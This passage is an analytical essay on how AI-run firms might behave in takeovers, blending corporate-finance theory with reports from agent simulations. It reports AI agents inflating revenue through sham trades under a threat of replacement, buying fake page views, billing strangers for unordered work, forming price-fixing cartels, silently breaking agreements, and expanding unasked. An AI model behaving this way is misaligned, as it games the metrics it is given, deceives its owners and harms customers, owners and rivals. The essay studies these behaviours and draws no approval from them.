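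The group then gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to earn money. None earned any regular revenue. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that together they sent 2,797 unsolicited emails. Qwen 3.8 sent 50 strangers invoices for $12,350 of work that nobody had ordered. Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views for its own website, which could raise a measure of success without creating anything an owner could use.

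*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of the goal more carefully, in a simulated coffee trade where AI agents ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers. Each agent was first told to maximise its own net income for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 as a roaster and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, against $3,163 for a rule-based roaster, so the newest models are no longer always worse than a simple rule. None of the tested models traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message, so there was no misconduct to report.

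The researchers then changed the instructions for both roasters. They told the agents that the board had set a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, would replace any manager that missed it, and did not care about profit. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed to its rival that each sell the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kg. Each firm would then book $30,000 of revenue, although neither would be any richer.

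A similar exchange can inflate profit. If one firm sells a kilogram of beans that cost it $7 for $12,000, it books a profit of $11,993. The beans it buys in return stay on its books at $12,000 and do not count as an expense until it uses them. This stops working if the accounting rules revalue unsold stock at market prices. With GPT-6 Astra running one roaster, the number of runs out of three that contained an inflated exchange was:

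| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Profit target, stock not revalued | Profit target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These schemes hurt the real business too. In one run, a roaster turned away orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up its $12,000 beans. Adding a single sentence to the instructions that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the inflated exchanges. But the agents then pursued the target in other ways, including selling below cost, which is legal but produces growth at the owners' expense.

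The new instructions combined a revenue target with a threat of replacement, so the experiment can't show how much the threat contributed. Some AI systems have acted to avoid replacement in scenarios designed to provoke that behavior, but how often they do depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

Owners could avoid much of this by not setting a growth target, but some want one. In July 2026 the startup Skyfall AI planned to buy a company and give an AI the authority to double its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Revenue can double because customers like the product, or because the company sells at a loss or buys other companies.

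AI managers have also expanded on their own initiative. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in a vending simulation, Claude Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor in order to dictate its prices. The model described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 went into wholesaling without being told to and offered other operators discounts if they followed its retail prices. Both models were trying to end up with the most money, so they may have wanted a larger business only as a way to make money. A bidder with a profit goal could want to buy a competitor for the same reason.

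### What a machine learns from human managers

An AI manager trained on the decisions of successful human managers could pick up their habits along with their skills. Nikolov, Schuerhoff and Wagner (2025) investigate this possibility in *AI in Corporate Governance*, an ECGI working paper. Economists normally assume that a manager maximises shareholder value and work out what the manager should do. The paper instead uses a machine to infer, from firms' actual investment and financing decisions, which goal would make those decisions sensible.

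Suppose a manager accepts every project that earns at least 5% a year and rejects the rest. An observer could infer that the manager treats capital as costing 5%. If the owners could earn 8% elsewhere at the same risk, the manager is underestimating the shadow cost of capital, which is what the firm gives up by tying up another dollar. This cost may not appear in the firm's accounts.

Now take a project that costs $100 million and earns 6% forever. To the owners it is worth

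$100 million × 6/8 = $75 million.

A machine that had copied the manager would value it at

$100 million × 6/5 = $120 million.

It would approve the project, report a gain of $20 million and cost the owners $25 million, without any desire for a larger company.

Nikolov and colleagues found this kind of bias in a large dataset. The machine learned from managers to underestimate the shadow cost of capital, so most standard models of the firm could not explain its decisions. The bias remained after the researchers accounted for difficulties in raising money, investment in intangible assets such as software, behavioural factors, and environmental and social goals. Schürhoff, presenting the work, called the result "over-investment and under-exploration".

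The method infers goals from decisions alone. If managers know of a benefit that the researchers' models leave out, such as experience that makes later projects cheaper, a sensible investment will look like disregard for the cost of capital. Accounting for the most obvious factors makes this error less likely but can't rule it out. The machine also learned from records of decisions, whereas language models learn mostly from text. That text includes the plans of managers who overinvested, but also finance textbooks that explain why they shouldn't have. The finding is therefore a stronger reason to expect overinvestment from AI trained to imitate managers than from language models in general.

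If the bias does carry over, it could become one of the shared failings that takeovers don't correct, because a target, a bidder and a lender whose AIs had learned from the same history would all value the project at $120 million. But the paper also proposes a way to measure how closely managers' decisions align with shareholder value and to remove the bias. A bidder that corrected its own AI this way would see that the project is worth only $75 million.

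### Whether AI-run rivals would compete

Shareholders get a better price when several bidders want their company, but AI agents that compete repeatedly have often tried to avoid competing. In a simulation by Andon Labs, three models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch). Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in these simulations and Sol broke two, according to TechFeed. Opus abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing about it for a week.

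Models differ in how readily they collude. In other simulations by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude. In five runs where models competed directly, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In one of these runs, Fable 5 colluded after describing price-fixing as unethical and illegal.

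Algorithms can also keep prices high without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices, and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war before gradually returning to the high price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models also arrived at high prices on their own, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were. Their results extended to auctions, which are closer to a takeover contest. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed that simulated trading programs can learn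 to trade less aggressively on their information. Share prices then contain less information for investors, including anyone looking for a badly run company.

A truce is harder to keep in takeovers than in these markets. A vending machine operator can answer a price cut the next day, and the learning programs had a very large number of rounds to learn the benefits of restraint. Large companies rarely come up for sale, and each one is different. A fund that breaks a truce to buy a company worth 140 for little more than 100 may gain more than its rivals could take back from it. But takeover bids are public, so nobody could hide a breach for a week as Opus 5 did. AI-run bidders may well try to share out targets, which would keep premiums low, but the experiments can't show whether they would succeed.

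### Whether one AI notices another's mistakes

In Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a superior, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, to make it more disciplined. Cash set sales targets, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash also tripled refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither AI objected, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law prohibits such contracts.

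People also had to intervene to keep the AI chief executive in its job. During a vote on its name, a staff member named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and another employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for that name. After someone suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the company's actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to take back control. A system this easily misled should not count the votes in a proxy fight.

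Using a model from a different developer helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random mistakes on questions with four possible answers would match about a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

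For takeovers this can matter enormously. Suppose an AI analyst misses 20% of wasteful companies, and five bidders each examine a target. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the waste is

0.2⁵ = 0.03%.

If all five make the same mistakes, it is 20%. The figure for real bidders would be somewhere in between, and adding more bidders would help less as their models became more alike.

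Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better in *CoffeeBench*. It had the same revenue target as GPT-6 Astra but turned down the exchange on the first day, because the price was about 33 times what consumers would pay and the sales had no economic substance. So one model can recognise another's failing, at least when the other states its plan in a message. A division that earns 3% while its accounts show rising profits would be harder to recognise.

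### Growth at the owners' expense

None of the live trials tested whether an AI manager with plenty of cash and poor projects would pay the cash out to human owners who could earn more on it elsewhere. The vending and software simulations don't test this either. Their scores count the money left in the business at the end, so a manager that saves cash for its owners does as well as one that wants to keep it.

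The evidence that AI managers seek growth is therefore limited. They have chased revenue at the owners' expense when their instructions made revenue the goal, and a few have expanded without instructions when expansion seemed likely to make more money. No trial has found one keeping cash that it knew its owners could use better, and two of the best runs in *CEO-Bench* suggest the opposite. The managers in the live trials lost money mostly because they were forgetful, gullible and too kind, and better models may not have these faults.

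The trials were also too small to reveal the problem. If Luna had invested all of its $100,000 at 3% instead of 8%, the owners would have earned about $1,700 less over four months, which nobody would have noticed beside a loss of $62,000. Andon Labs is also an unusual owner. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that its founders want to learn what AI can and can't do rather than earn a retail margin, and that they plan to keep the shop open for the full three-year lease.

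Researchers could build a better test without much difficulty. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts models in charge of the finances of a simulated lender with $15 million in cash and 10.5 million shares, and runs the simulation for 132 months. Researchers could give a similar company too few good projects, let the AI pay dividends, and tell it only to manage the company well. They could then measure how much the AI reinvests at 3% when shareholders could earn 8% elsewhere, and whether a second AI, given the chance to buy the company, would use the cash differently.

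## Which bidder wins control, and what it wants

A company for sale usually goes to whoever offers its shareholders the most, and shareholders who sell for cash have no reason to care what happens to it afterward. The most a bidder will pay depends partly on security value, which is the total value the company's shares would have under that bidder's management. It also depends on the private benefit of control, which is what control is worth to the bidder beyond its share of the security value.

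A human controller's private benefits may be money, such as an inflated salary or cheap supplies for another business. In 1989 the American investor T. Boone Pickens bought a large stake in Koito, a Japanese maker of car parts, and alleged that Koito had for years subsidised its sales to Toyota, another big shareholder. The benefit can also be prestige. For a growth-seeking AI management, the benefit would be command of the company's resources. The AI would have no money of its own to spend, so a private benefit of 60 means that it would let its own shareholders lose up to 60 to get control.

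### An auction that goes to the wrong bidder

Take the company that is worth 100 under its incumbent and 140 under an owner-serving bidder. A growth-seeking bidder now competes for it. Leaving out the costs of bidding, they can pay:

| | Security value | Private benefit | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-serving bidder | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Growth-seeking bidder | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The owner-serving bidder drops out at 140, and the growth-seeker wins by offering slightly more. The target's shareholders gain 40, while the winner's shareholders lose 50 because they pay 140 for something worth 90. Together the two groups lose 10, and an investor who owns the same fraction of both companies bears that fraction of the loss. If the owner-serving bidder had won, its shareholders and the target's would together have gained 40, whatever the price. The growth-seeker wins because its private benefit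 of 60 exceeds the 50 by which its management is worse for owners than its rival's.

This sale is efficient by the usual economic definition, which counts private benefits, because 90 + 60 is more than 140. Counting them makes some sense when the controller is a person who enjoys the 60. With an AI management, the 60 may measure only how strongly the system pursues resources. Combined value, the security value of bidder and target together, excludes private benefits, so it better measures what human owners receive.

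A private benefit of 60 is large by human standards. Economists estimate private benefits by comparing the price of a controlling block with the price of ordinary shares after the sale becomes public. Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales did this for 39 countries in *Private Benefits of Control* (2004) and found an average of 14% of the value of a company's shares, with national averages from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. But those figures reflect what buyers expected to gain personally from control. A management that spends other people's money to make its firm larger may expect no such gain, so it might pay well over 14% of the shares' value for control.

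### Votes without the cash flow

If the growth-seeker valued control at only 40, it could pay at most 130 and would lose to the owner-serving bidder. This result depends on every bidder having to buy all the shares and each share having one vote. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained why in *One Share–One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control* (1988).

Suppose that all the votes belong to a class of shares that receives 20% of the company's cash flow, while non-voting shares receive the other 80%. The growth-seeker can now pay

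20% × 90 + 40 = 58

for the voting shares, against the owner-serving bidder's

20% × 140 = 28.

The growth-seeker wins with a bid of just over 28. The voting shares were worth 20, so their holders gain 8. The non-voting shares fall from 80 to 72, so their holders lose 8. The bidder's own shareholders lose 10, because it paid 28 for shares worth 18.

In general, if the voting shares carry a fraction s of the cash flow, the growth-seeker wins whenever

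private benefit > s × (140 − 90).

With one vote per share and a bid for every share, s is 100%, and the growth-seeker needs a private benefit above 50 to win. If s is 20%, it needs only more than 10. Even with one vote per share, the growth-seeker would also have an advantage if bidders could stop at half the shares, because it could pay up to 85 for that half and the owner-serving bidder only 70.

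In Grossman and Hart's analysis, one vote per share is not always best for shareholders. If the owner-serving bidder also has a private benefit, say of 10, a closer contest for the votes can force it to pay most of that benefit to the sellers. With 61% of the cash flow in the voting shares, it would have to pay about 95 for them, and the non-voting shares would be worth about 55. Shareholders would have 150 in total, compared with at most 140 under one vote per share. But at 59%, the growth-seeker would win and the total would be about 130. A company would therefore need to know its future bidders very well before choosing such a structure.

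Concentrated votes can also help owners supervise managers between takeovers. A founder with most of the votes can dismiss a bad chief executive or refuse to sell to a growth-seeker. In their survey of the theory, Mike Burkart and Samuel Lee therefore treat it as an open question whether legally requiring one vote per share would improve corporate governance.

### Buying control from one large holder

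When a company already has a controlling shareholder, a buyer can get control without making the other shareholders any offer. Lucian Bebchuk's *Efficient and Inefficient Sales of Corporate Control* (1994) compares two rules for these sales. The market rule, which the United States follows, lets the controller sell at a private price. The equal opportunity rule, which some other countries follow, entitles the remaining shareholders to sell on the same terms.

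Suppose the controller owns 40% of a company with a security value of 100 and has a private benefit of 10. Under the buyer, the security value would be 80 and the private benefit 25. The block is worth

40% × 100 + 10 = 50

to the seller and

40% × 80 + 25 = 57

to the buyer. Under the market rule they can agree on 54, and the other shareholders lose 12. This sale is inefficient even if private benefits count, because the total falls from 110 to 105.

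The equal opportunity rule prevents this sale. The controller wants at least 50 for 40% of the shares, which implies a price of 125 for the whole company, but the buyer values it at only 105. The rule can also stop a good sale. If the buyer raised the security value to 115 and had a private benefit of 5, the block would be worth 51 to it, and the market rule would allow the sale. Under the equal opportunity rule, the buyer would have to pay 125 for a company worth 120 to it, so the sale would fail and the other shareholders would miss a gain of 9.

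Bebchuk shows that the market rule is better overall if old and new controllers have characteristics drawn from the same distributions, meaning that buyers as a group are no greedier and no less able than sellers. Relying on this result would be risky if human founders were selling to AI-run firms. If the buyers generally valued control more than the founders did, more of the sales under the market rule would be harmful.

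### How far a growth-seeker can go

In the auction, the incumbent managed the company badly for no stated reason. The British economist Robin Marris attributed such management to the pursuit of growth. In *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise* (1963) and his book *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964), he described managers who want the firm to grow as fast as possible but also want to keep their jobs.

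In the model, demand for the firm's products and its stock of capital grow at the same rate. Capital grows at

g = α × p,

where p is the yearly profit per dollar of assets and α is the amount of new investment that the firm finances per dollar of profit. A higher α means faster growth and lower dividends. To sell the additional output, the firm has to move into new products and markets, and beyond some point these earn less, so p falls. Koutsoyiannis (1975) describes two limits on growth in this model: the capacity of the management team, and the financial caution of managers who want job security.

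Marris measured that security by the valuation ratio, the firm's market value divided by the value of its assets. In a simple case where growth, profit rate and required return r stay constant forever, the ratio is

(p − g) ÷ (r − g).

The profit rates below are invented, but they fall as growth rises, as Marris expected. The firm has assets of 100, and its owners require a return of 8%.

| Growth per year | Profit | Reinvested | Paid out | Market value |
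|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 125 |
| 2% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| 4% | 9 | 4 | 5 | 125 |
| 5% | 8 | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| 6% | 7 | 6 | 1 | 50 |

An owner-serving management chooses 2% growth, while a growth-seeking management with no fear of takeover would choose at least 6%. If owner-serving bidders will bid for the firm once they can raise its value by more than 33, the growth-seeker can go as far as 5%, where the firm's market value is 100 and its valuation ratio is 1. At 6%, a bidder would buy the firm, return it to 2% growth and gain 83 before costs. The threat of takeover therefore keeps the market value from falling below 100, but the owners still lose 33.

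The floor is less exact in practice. *Marris Model*, a teaching text by Patrick McNutt, notes that many things besides growth affect a firm's valuation and that even very good managers would struggle to control it. A prudent growth-seeker would therefore leave some margin above the floor. To allow for this, Hiroyuki Odagiri's *Takeovers and managerial choice* (1981) includes an alternative version in which managers weigh the growth rate against the probability of survival. An AI that forecast its firm's share price well would need a smaller margin and could reinvest more of the owners' money.

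Some evidence supports the floor. McNutt's companion text *The Classic Marris Model* cites a 1986 study by Bartley and Boardman that found a robust link between low valuation ratios and takeovers, though the link has looked much weaker in other samples. Kuehn (1975), in *Takeover Raiders and The Growth Maximisation Hypothesis*, also reported that acquired companies fitted Marris's constraint. He saw that this did not show that managers sought growth, because a profit-maximising raider would buy undervalued companies whatever had made them cheap. He therefore examined whether the raiders themselves were maximising growth.

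### Raiders that also want to grow

Manne's bidder buys a company because it can run the company better. Mueller's *A Theory of Conglomerate Mergers* (1969) offers a different explanation of why companies bought others in unrelated industries, where there was often little to improve. If managers seek growth and discount future profits at a lower rate than shareholders do, almost any company will look cheap to them.

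Suppose a target earns 8 a year forever and pays it all out. Owners who require 8% value it at 100. A management that discounts at 5% values it at

8 ÷ 0.05 = 160,

so it can outbid even an owner-serving bidder who would raise the value to 140. An AI would not have to want growth to do this. A machine that had learned to underestimate the cost of capital, like the one in the study by Nikolov and colleagues, would make the same bid by mistake.

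Mueller later added a life cycle to his theory. A young firm has better uses for money than its shareholders do, so managers and owners both want it to grow. As its markets mature, managers keep a larger part of its shrinking profits to continue growing, and buying other companies is one way to spend them. *Does Management Matter for Conglomerate Mergers?* (Bischof, 1995) compared this theory with the corporate control theory on a sample of American conglomerate mergers from the 1980s. The results generally favoured the life cycle theory. One would most expect to find growth-seeking acquirers in conglomerate mergers, so these results are weak evidence about takeovers in general.

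The kind of bidder also matters when a business ought to shrink. Lambrecht and Myers, in *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment*, model a firm in a declining industry whose managers can close it and release its capital to investors. Without takeovers or debt, the managers always close it too late. In the model, raiders close it at the best time, hostile bids from other companies come at that time or too early, and mergers of equals lead to closure that is too late. An AI-run bidder that seeks growth might close the business promptly but keep the capital instead of returning it to investors.

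### Which companies they would buy

Marris's floor came from bidders who would return the firm to 2% growth. If every bidder preferred 5%, buying the firm that grew at 6% would raise its value by 50 instead of 83, and no bidder would want to change the growth rate of a firm that grew at 5%. Takeovers might then threaten different companies.

One firm in the table grows at 2% and pays out 8 a year, and another grows at 5% and pays out 3. A growth-seeking raider would run either at 5%, so each would have a security value of 100 under its control. The most the raider would pay depends on what it wants from control. It might value cash that it can redirect from shareholders to expansion, for instance at 10 for every dollar a year. Or it might want size for its own sake and value any company with assets of 100 at an extra 50.

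| | Firm growing at 2% | Firm growing at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | 133 | 100 |
| Security value under the raider | 100 | 100 |
| Highest price if it wants cash to redirect | 150 | 100 |
| Highest price if it wants size | 150 | 150 |

A raider that wants cash to redirect can offer a premium only for the firm that serves its owners. It has no reason to buy the firm growing at 5%, which already spends its money as the raider would. A raider that wants size would prefer the 5% firm, because it has the same assets at a lower price. Marris's floor then survives in a weaker form. A cheap company still attracts bids, but its owners get only the premium, and the growth policy continues.

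It is unclear which of these describes AI-run bidders. A system would try to make its firm larger if it wanted more resources under its own command or measured success by the firm's revenue. If many firms used the same model, and it favoured expansion at any firm, not only its own, it would gain little by replacing a copy of itself. Its obvious target would be a firm that paid out cash instead of expanding. A bidder that underestimated the cost of capital would also choose that firm, because it would wrongly conclude that managers who turned down projects earning 6% were running the company badly.

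An owner-serving incumbent could protect itself from such raiders by raising growth to 5%, which would leave them nothing to redirect but would cost its shareholders 33. Fear of takeovers would then cause the waste it is supposed to prevent. A better defence is for the company to borrow against its future profits and pay the money to shareholders at once. A raider would still have to pay the lenders, so it would have much less cash to redirect. Jensen recommended debt for a similar reason, because it commits managers to paying out cash they might otherwise waste. However, debt also raises the risk of bankruptcy in a bad year.

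If bidders mainly targeted owner-serving companies, takeovers would also remove the wrong managers. In the earlier example where 70% of replacements sought growth, 65% of companies ended up with growth-seeking managers. If takeovers instead removed 4% of growth-seeking managers and 5% of owner-serving ones each year, that share would be 74%.

### What one owner-serving rival is worth

The target's shareholders got 140 in the auction because an owner-serving bidder was ready to pay nearly as much. That bidder keeps the price up even though it loses, but only if it can finance its bid. If its lenders refuse to fund a bid above 110, the growth-seeker can win at just over 110.

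The rival also needs a reason to take part. If it expects to lose, it will not spend 5 on preparing an offer, and without that offer the growth-seeker could pay far less than 140. The rival could buy a stake in the target beforehand. If it buys 12.5% at a price that values the company at 100, it makes 5 when the growth-seeker pays 140, which covers the cost of preparing its offer. The target could also promise to cover the rival's expenses. Its shareholders should welcome this if spending 5 on a losing bidder raises the price by 30 or 40.

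Without such a rival, shareholders could even end up selling at a loss. Suppose that the only bidder is the growth-seeker, that it offers 95, and that it does not plan to squeeze out shareholders who refuse. For every 100 of shares at their present value, a small shareholder then receives:

| | Sells | Keeps the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Bid succeeds | 95 | 90 |
| Bid fails | 100 | 100 |

Each shareholder does better by selling if the bid succeeds and no worse if it fails, so all of them may sell shares worth 100 for 95. This is the reverse of the free-rider problem. A board that served the shareholders would use a poison pill against such a bid. If the board trusted an AI management, the shareholders would depend on that management's advice.

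Several growth-seekers bidding against each other would give the sellers a better price. If they valued control at 60 and 45, the winner would pay just over 135. If they ran on the same model and both valued it at 60, they would push the price to 150. A truce like the price-fixing in the vending machine simulations would bring it back to about 100. For the company worth 90 to owners under any growth-seeker, the results are:

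| Bidders | Price | Target's holders | Winner's holders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-seeker (60) and owner-serving rival | 140 | +40 | −50 | −10 |
| Growth-seekers (60 and 45) | 135 | +35 | −45 | −10 |
| Growth-seekers (60 and 60) | 150 | +50 | −60 | −10 |
| Growth-seekers with a truce | 100 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Growth-seeker (40) and owner-serving rival | 130 | +30 | +10 | +40 |

The figures in brackets are private benefits. The last row assumes that the owner-serving winner can squeeze out shareholders who hold out for more than 130.

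A person who owns only the target's shares should want as many bidders as possible, whatever they plan to do with the company. But many people own shares in nearly every large company through index funds, and for them a higher price only moves money from one holding to another. Together, these investors lose 10 in each of the first four rows. They gain only if an owner-serving bidder wins, or if something stops the growth-seeker from spending its shareholders' money on the bid.

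## Who disciplines the winning bidder

The growth-seeking bidder in the auction paid 140 for a company worth 90 under its management, so its shareholders lost 50. They could try to remove the managers responsible. Lenders could refuse to finance the next purchase, and another firm could buy the bidder. If any of these checks worked reliably, growth-seeking managements would not last long, however many auctions they won.

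The bidder's shareholders usually learn of a purchase only when the managers announce it. American stock exchange rules generally give them a vote if the company pays with new shares equal to at least 20% of its existing ones, but not if it pays cash. They can sell their shares either way, and the change in the share price shows what investors think of the purchase.

### What acquirers' shareholders lose

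Acquirers' shareholders lost $240 billion around acquisition announcements from 1998 through 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar their companies spent on acquisitions, according to *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2005). In all of the 1980s, they lost $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar. Yet the average acquisition between 1998 and 2001 slightly raised the acquirer's share price. In a 2003 working paper, Moeller and colleagues traced the losses to the 87 acquisitions, out of 4,136, that each lost the acquirer's shareholders more than $1 billion. Shareholders lost $397 billion on these 87 and gained $157 billion on all the others together.

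The companies that made these purchases had very high valuations, and investors had welcomed their earlier acquisitions. Moeller and colleagues think that a high share price may free managers to keep buying after they have run out of good targets. This is a problem for Manne's theory because a high share price also keeps hostile bidders away, so the market for corporate control could threaten these managers only after they had done the damage.

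The $240 billion probably overstates the losses caused by the acquisitions themselves. In the 87 large cases, shareholders lost an average of $2.31 for every dollar their company spent. A company can't easily lose more than the whole price by overpaying, so investors must also have concluded that the acquirer's existing business was worth less than they had thought.

Losses also depend on what a company buys. NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions* reports that shareholders lost 5.9 cents per dollar spent on listed companies over 20 years, but gained overall when their company bought a subsidiary from another firm. Newer data on listed targets are similar. De Bodt, Cousin and Roll (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests*, examined 1,935 American acquisitions from 1994 to 2014 and found that the acquirer's shares fell by an average of 1.38% over three days. The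 average premium was 42%.

### Whether the two companies gain together

Defenders of takeovers reply that the target's shareholders usually gain more than the acquirer's lose. A table compiled by Maloney (2004) gives the average change in share value in four studies:

| Acquisitions in | Target | Bidder | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1984 | +31.8% | +1.0% | +7.4% |
| 1971–1982 | +26.9% | −1.5% | +3.7% |
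| 1972–1987 | +23.6% | −1.1% | +3.7% |
| 1990–1999 | +20.2% | −0.4% | +3.6% |

Someone who owned both companies in the average deal came out ahead, but such averages normally count every deal equally, whatever its size. Suppose nine deals each raise a combined value of $1 billion by 4%, and a tenth lowers a combined value of $100 billion by 3%. The average change is +3.3%, but investors who own all the companies lose $2.64 billion. Something similar happened around 2000. In the purchases of listed companies that Moeller and colleagues studied, combined value rose by $12 billion in the 1980s and fell by $134 billion from 1998 through 2001.

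*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* goes further and argues that research has found no lasting benefit from mergers for owners or anyone else, with exceptions that are mostly small deals between small firms. It cites studies in which acquirers later sold a third or more of what they had bought. A later sale does not prove that a purchase failed, and the combined gains in Maloney's table are hard to dismiss entirely. But the article and the dollar figures suggest that the largest deals are the most dangerous for owners, and a growth-seeking bidder has the most to gain from those deals.

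### Overconfident bidders

Managers may overpay even when they aren't seeking growth. In *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (1986), Richard Roll attributed many takeovers to managers who trust their own valuations too much. Suppose a target is worth 100 to any buyer, and five bidders estimate its value at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The estimates are right on average, but the bidder with the highest estimate wins at a price just above 110 and loses about 10. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful bidder would offer less than its estimate to allow for it, but in Roll's account overconfident managers don't.

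The problem can arise even with a single bidder, because the market price is already an estimate of the target's value. A manager who estimates a lower value makes no offer, so only the overestimates lead to takeovers. *Overpaying in Corporate Takeovers* looked at 96 acquisitions completed between 1974 and 1983 and found that, on average, the winning premium was higher than the market's estimate of the gain.

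De Bodt and colleagues tested for overpayment more directly. A higher bid is more likely to succeed but leaves the bidder less profit. If the target is worth 140 to the bidder, and an offer of 120 has a 60% chance of success, the expected profit is

60% × (140 − 120) = 12.

If an offer of 130 has an 80% chance of succeeding, the expected profit is only 8, so a bidder that maximised profit would not raise its offer. De Bodt and colleagues found that bidders typically offered more than the most profitable amount. They linked this to conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders, and found only indirect evidence of hubris. They also cite researchers who disagree, including one who estimates that acquisitions raise the acquirer's value by more than 13% after allowing for what the announcement reveals about its existing business.

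An AI could correct for the winner's curse with a routine calculation, so hubris may be one of the easier human failings to remove. But a growth-seeking AI would overpay knowingly. If the bidders all used the same model, their estimates would be closer together, and the winner would overpay less relative to its rivals' estimates. But all the estimates could be too high, and the market price would then be the only sign of the error.

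### When a bad bidder becomes a target

If a company's share price falls because it overpaid for an acquisition, somebody can buy the company and undo the deal. *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?* (Mitchell and Lehn, 1990) gives the best evidence that this happens. Mitchell and Lehn sorted 1,158 American companies by whether each became a takeover target between January 1980 and July 1988, then looked at 401 large acquisitions that some of these companies made from 1982 to 1986. From five days before each announcement to 40 days after it, the shares of companies that became targets fell 3.4% compared with expectations, while the shares of companies that nobody tried to buy rose 3.3%.

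Takeovers also seem to have reversed many of the bad purchases. Mitchell reports in *The Value of Corporate Takeovers* that target companies or their new owners later sold 41% of the businesses the targets had acquired, compared with 9% at companies that were never targets. The targets' losses came almost entirely from the acquisitions that were later sold. Targets had sold only two of their acquisitions before a bidder appeared, so most of their managers evidently did not correct their mistakes voluntarily.

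The tire maker Goodyear bought an oil and gas company, Celeron, for about $800 million in 1983, and Goodyear's shares fell 10% on the day of the announcement. In October 1986 the financier James Goldsmith tried to take over Goodyear, sell its petroleum business and concentrate on tires. Goodyear defeated him by borrowing heavily, buying back about half its shares and selling most of its petroleum assets, which gave shareholders most of what he had promised.

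This discipline depended on a very active takeover market. About 40% of the companies in Mitchell and Lehn's sample received a friendly or hostile bid within eight and a half years. At the time, bidders could use junk bonds (high-interest, high-risk debt) to buy companies much larger than themselves. Hostile takeovers had become rare by the time of the giant losses around 2000. Goldsmith's desire to sell the petroleum business also mattered, because a growth-seeking AI might have added it to its own.

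### What lenders prevent

Jensen thought debt could achieve much of what a takeover does. Managers can promise to pay out future cash by raising the dividend, but they can cut it later. If the company instead borrows and hands the money to shareholders, it has to pay the lenders every year, and they can take it to court if it doesn't. In the studies Jensen reviewed, share prices rose between 2% and 22% over two days when companies replaced shares with debt or made similar changes.

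Jensen admired leveraged buyouts for the same reason. The new owners often borrowed ten dollars for every dollar of their own, and top managers commonly received 15% to 20% of the shares. In his 1989 article *Eclipse of the Public Corporation*, he predicted that such firms would replace the listed company in slow-growing industries. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, summarises Jensen's conclusion more cautiously, saying that the listed company suits some businesses badly, especially those where close supervision and heavy debt could prevent a lot of waste.

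Mitchell and two colleagues found that investors reacted better to acquisitions by companies with more debt. They couldn't tell whether debt improved the decisions or good managers found it easier to borrow. The more indebted companies also bought more and larger firms, so debt did not stop them from expanding.

In fact, lenders may happily finance a purchase that harms shareholders, because the shareholders bear the first losses. Suppose a growth-seeking firm has assets worth 200 and no debt. It borrows 140 to buy a company worth 90 under its management, then does the same again:

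| | Assets | Debt | Shareholders' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| After one purchase | 290 | 140 | 150 |
| After two | 380 | 280 | 100 |
| After three | 470 | 420 | 50 |

Lenders who insist that equity stay above 20% of assets will finance the first two purchases and refuse the third. By then the shareholders have already lost half their money. The debt restrains the firm afterwards, since at 6% it owes 16.8 a year in interest. But a firm that had built up 280 in cash by paying no dividends could have made both purchases without borrowing.

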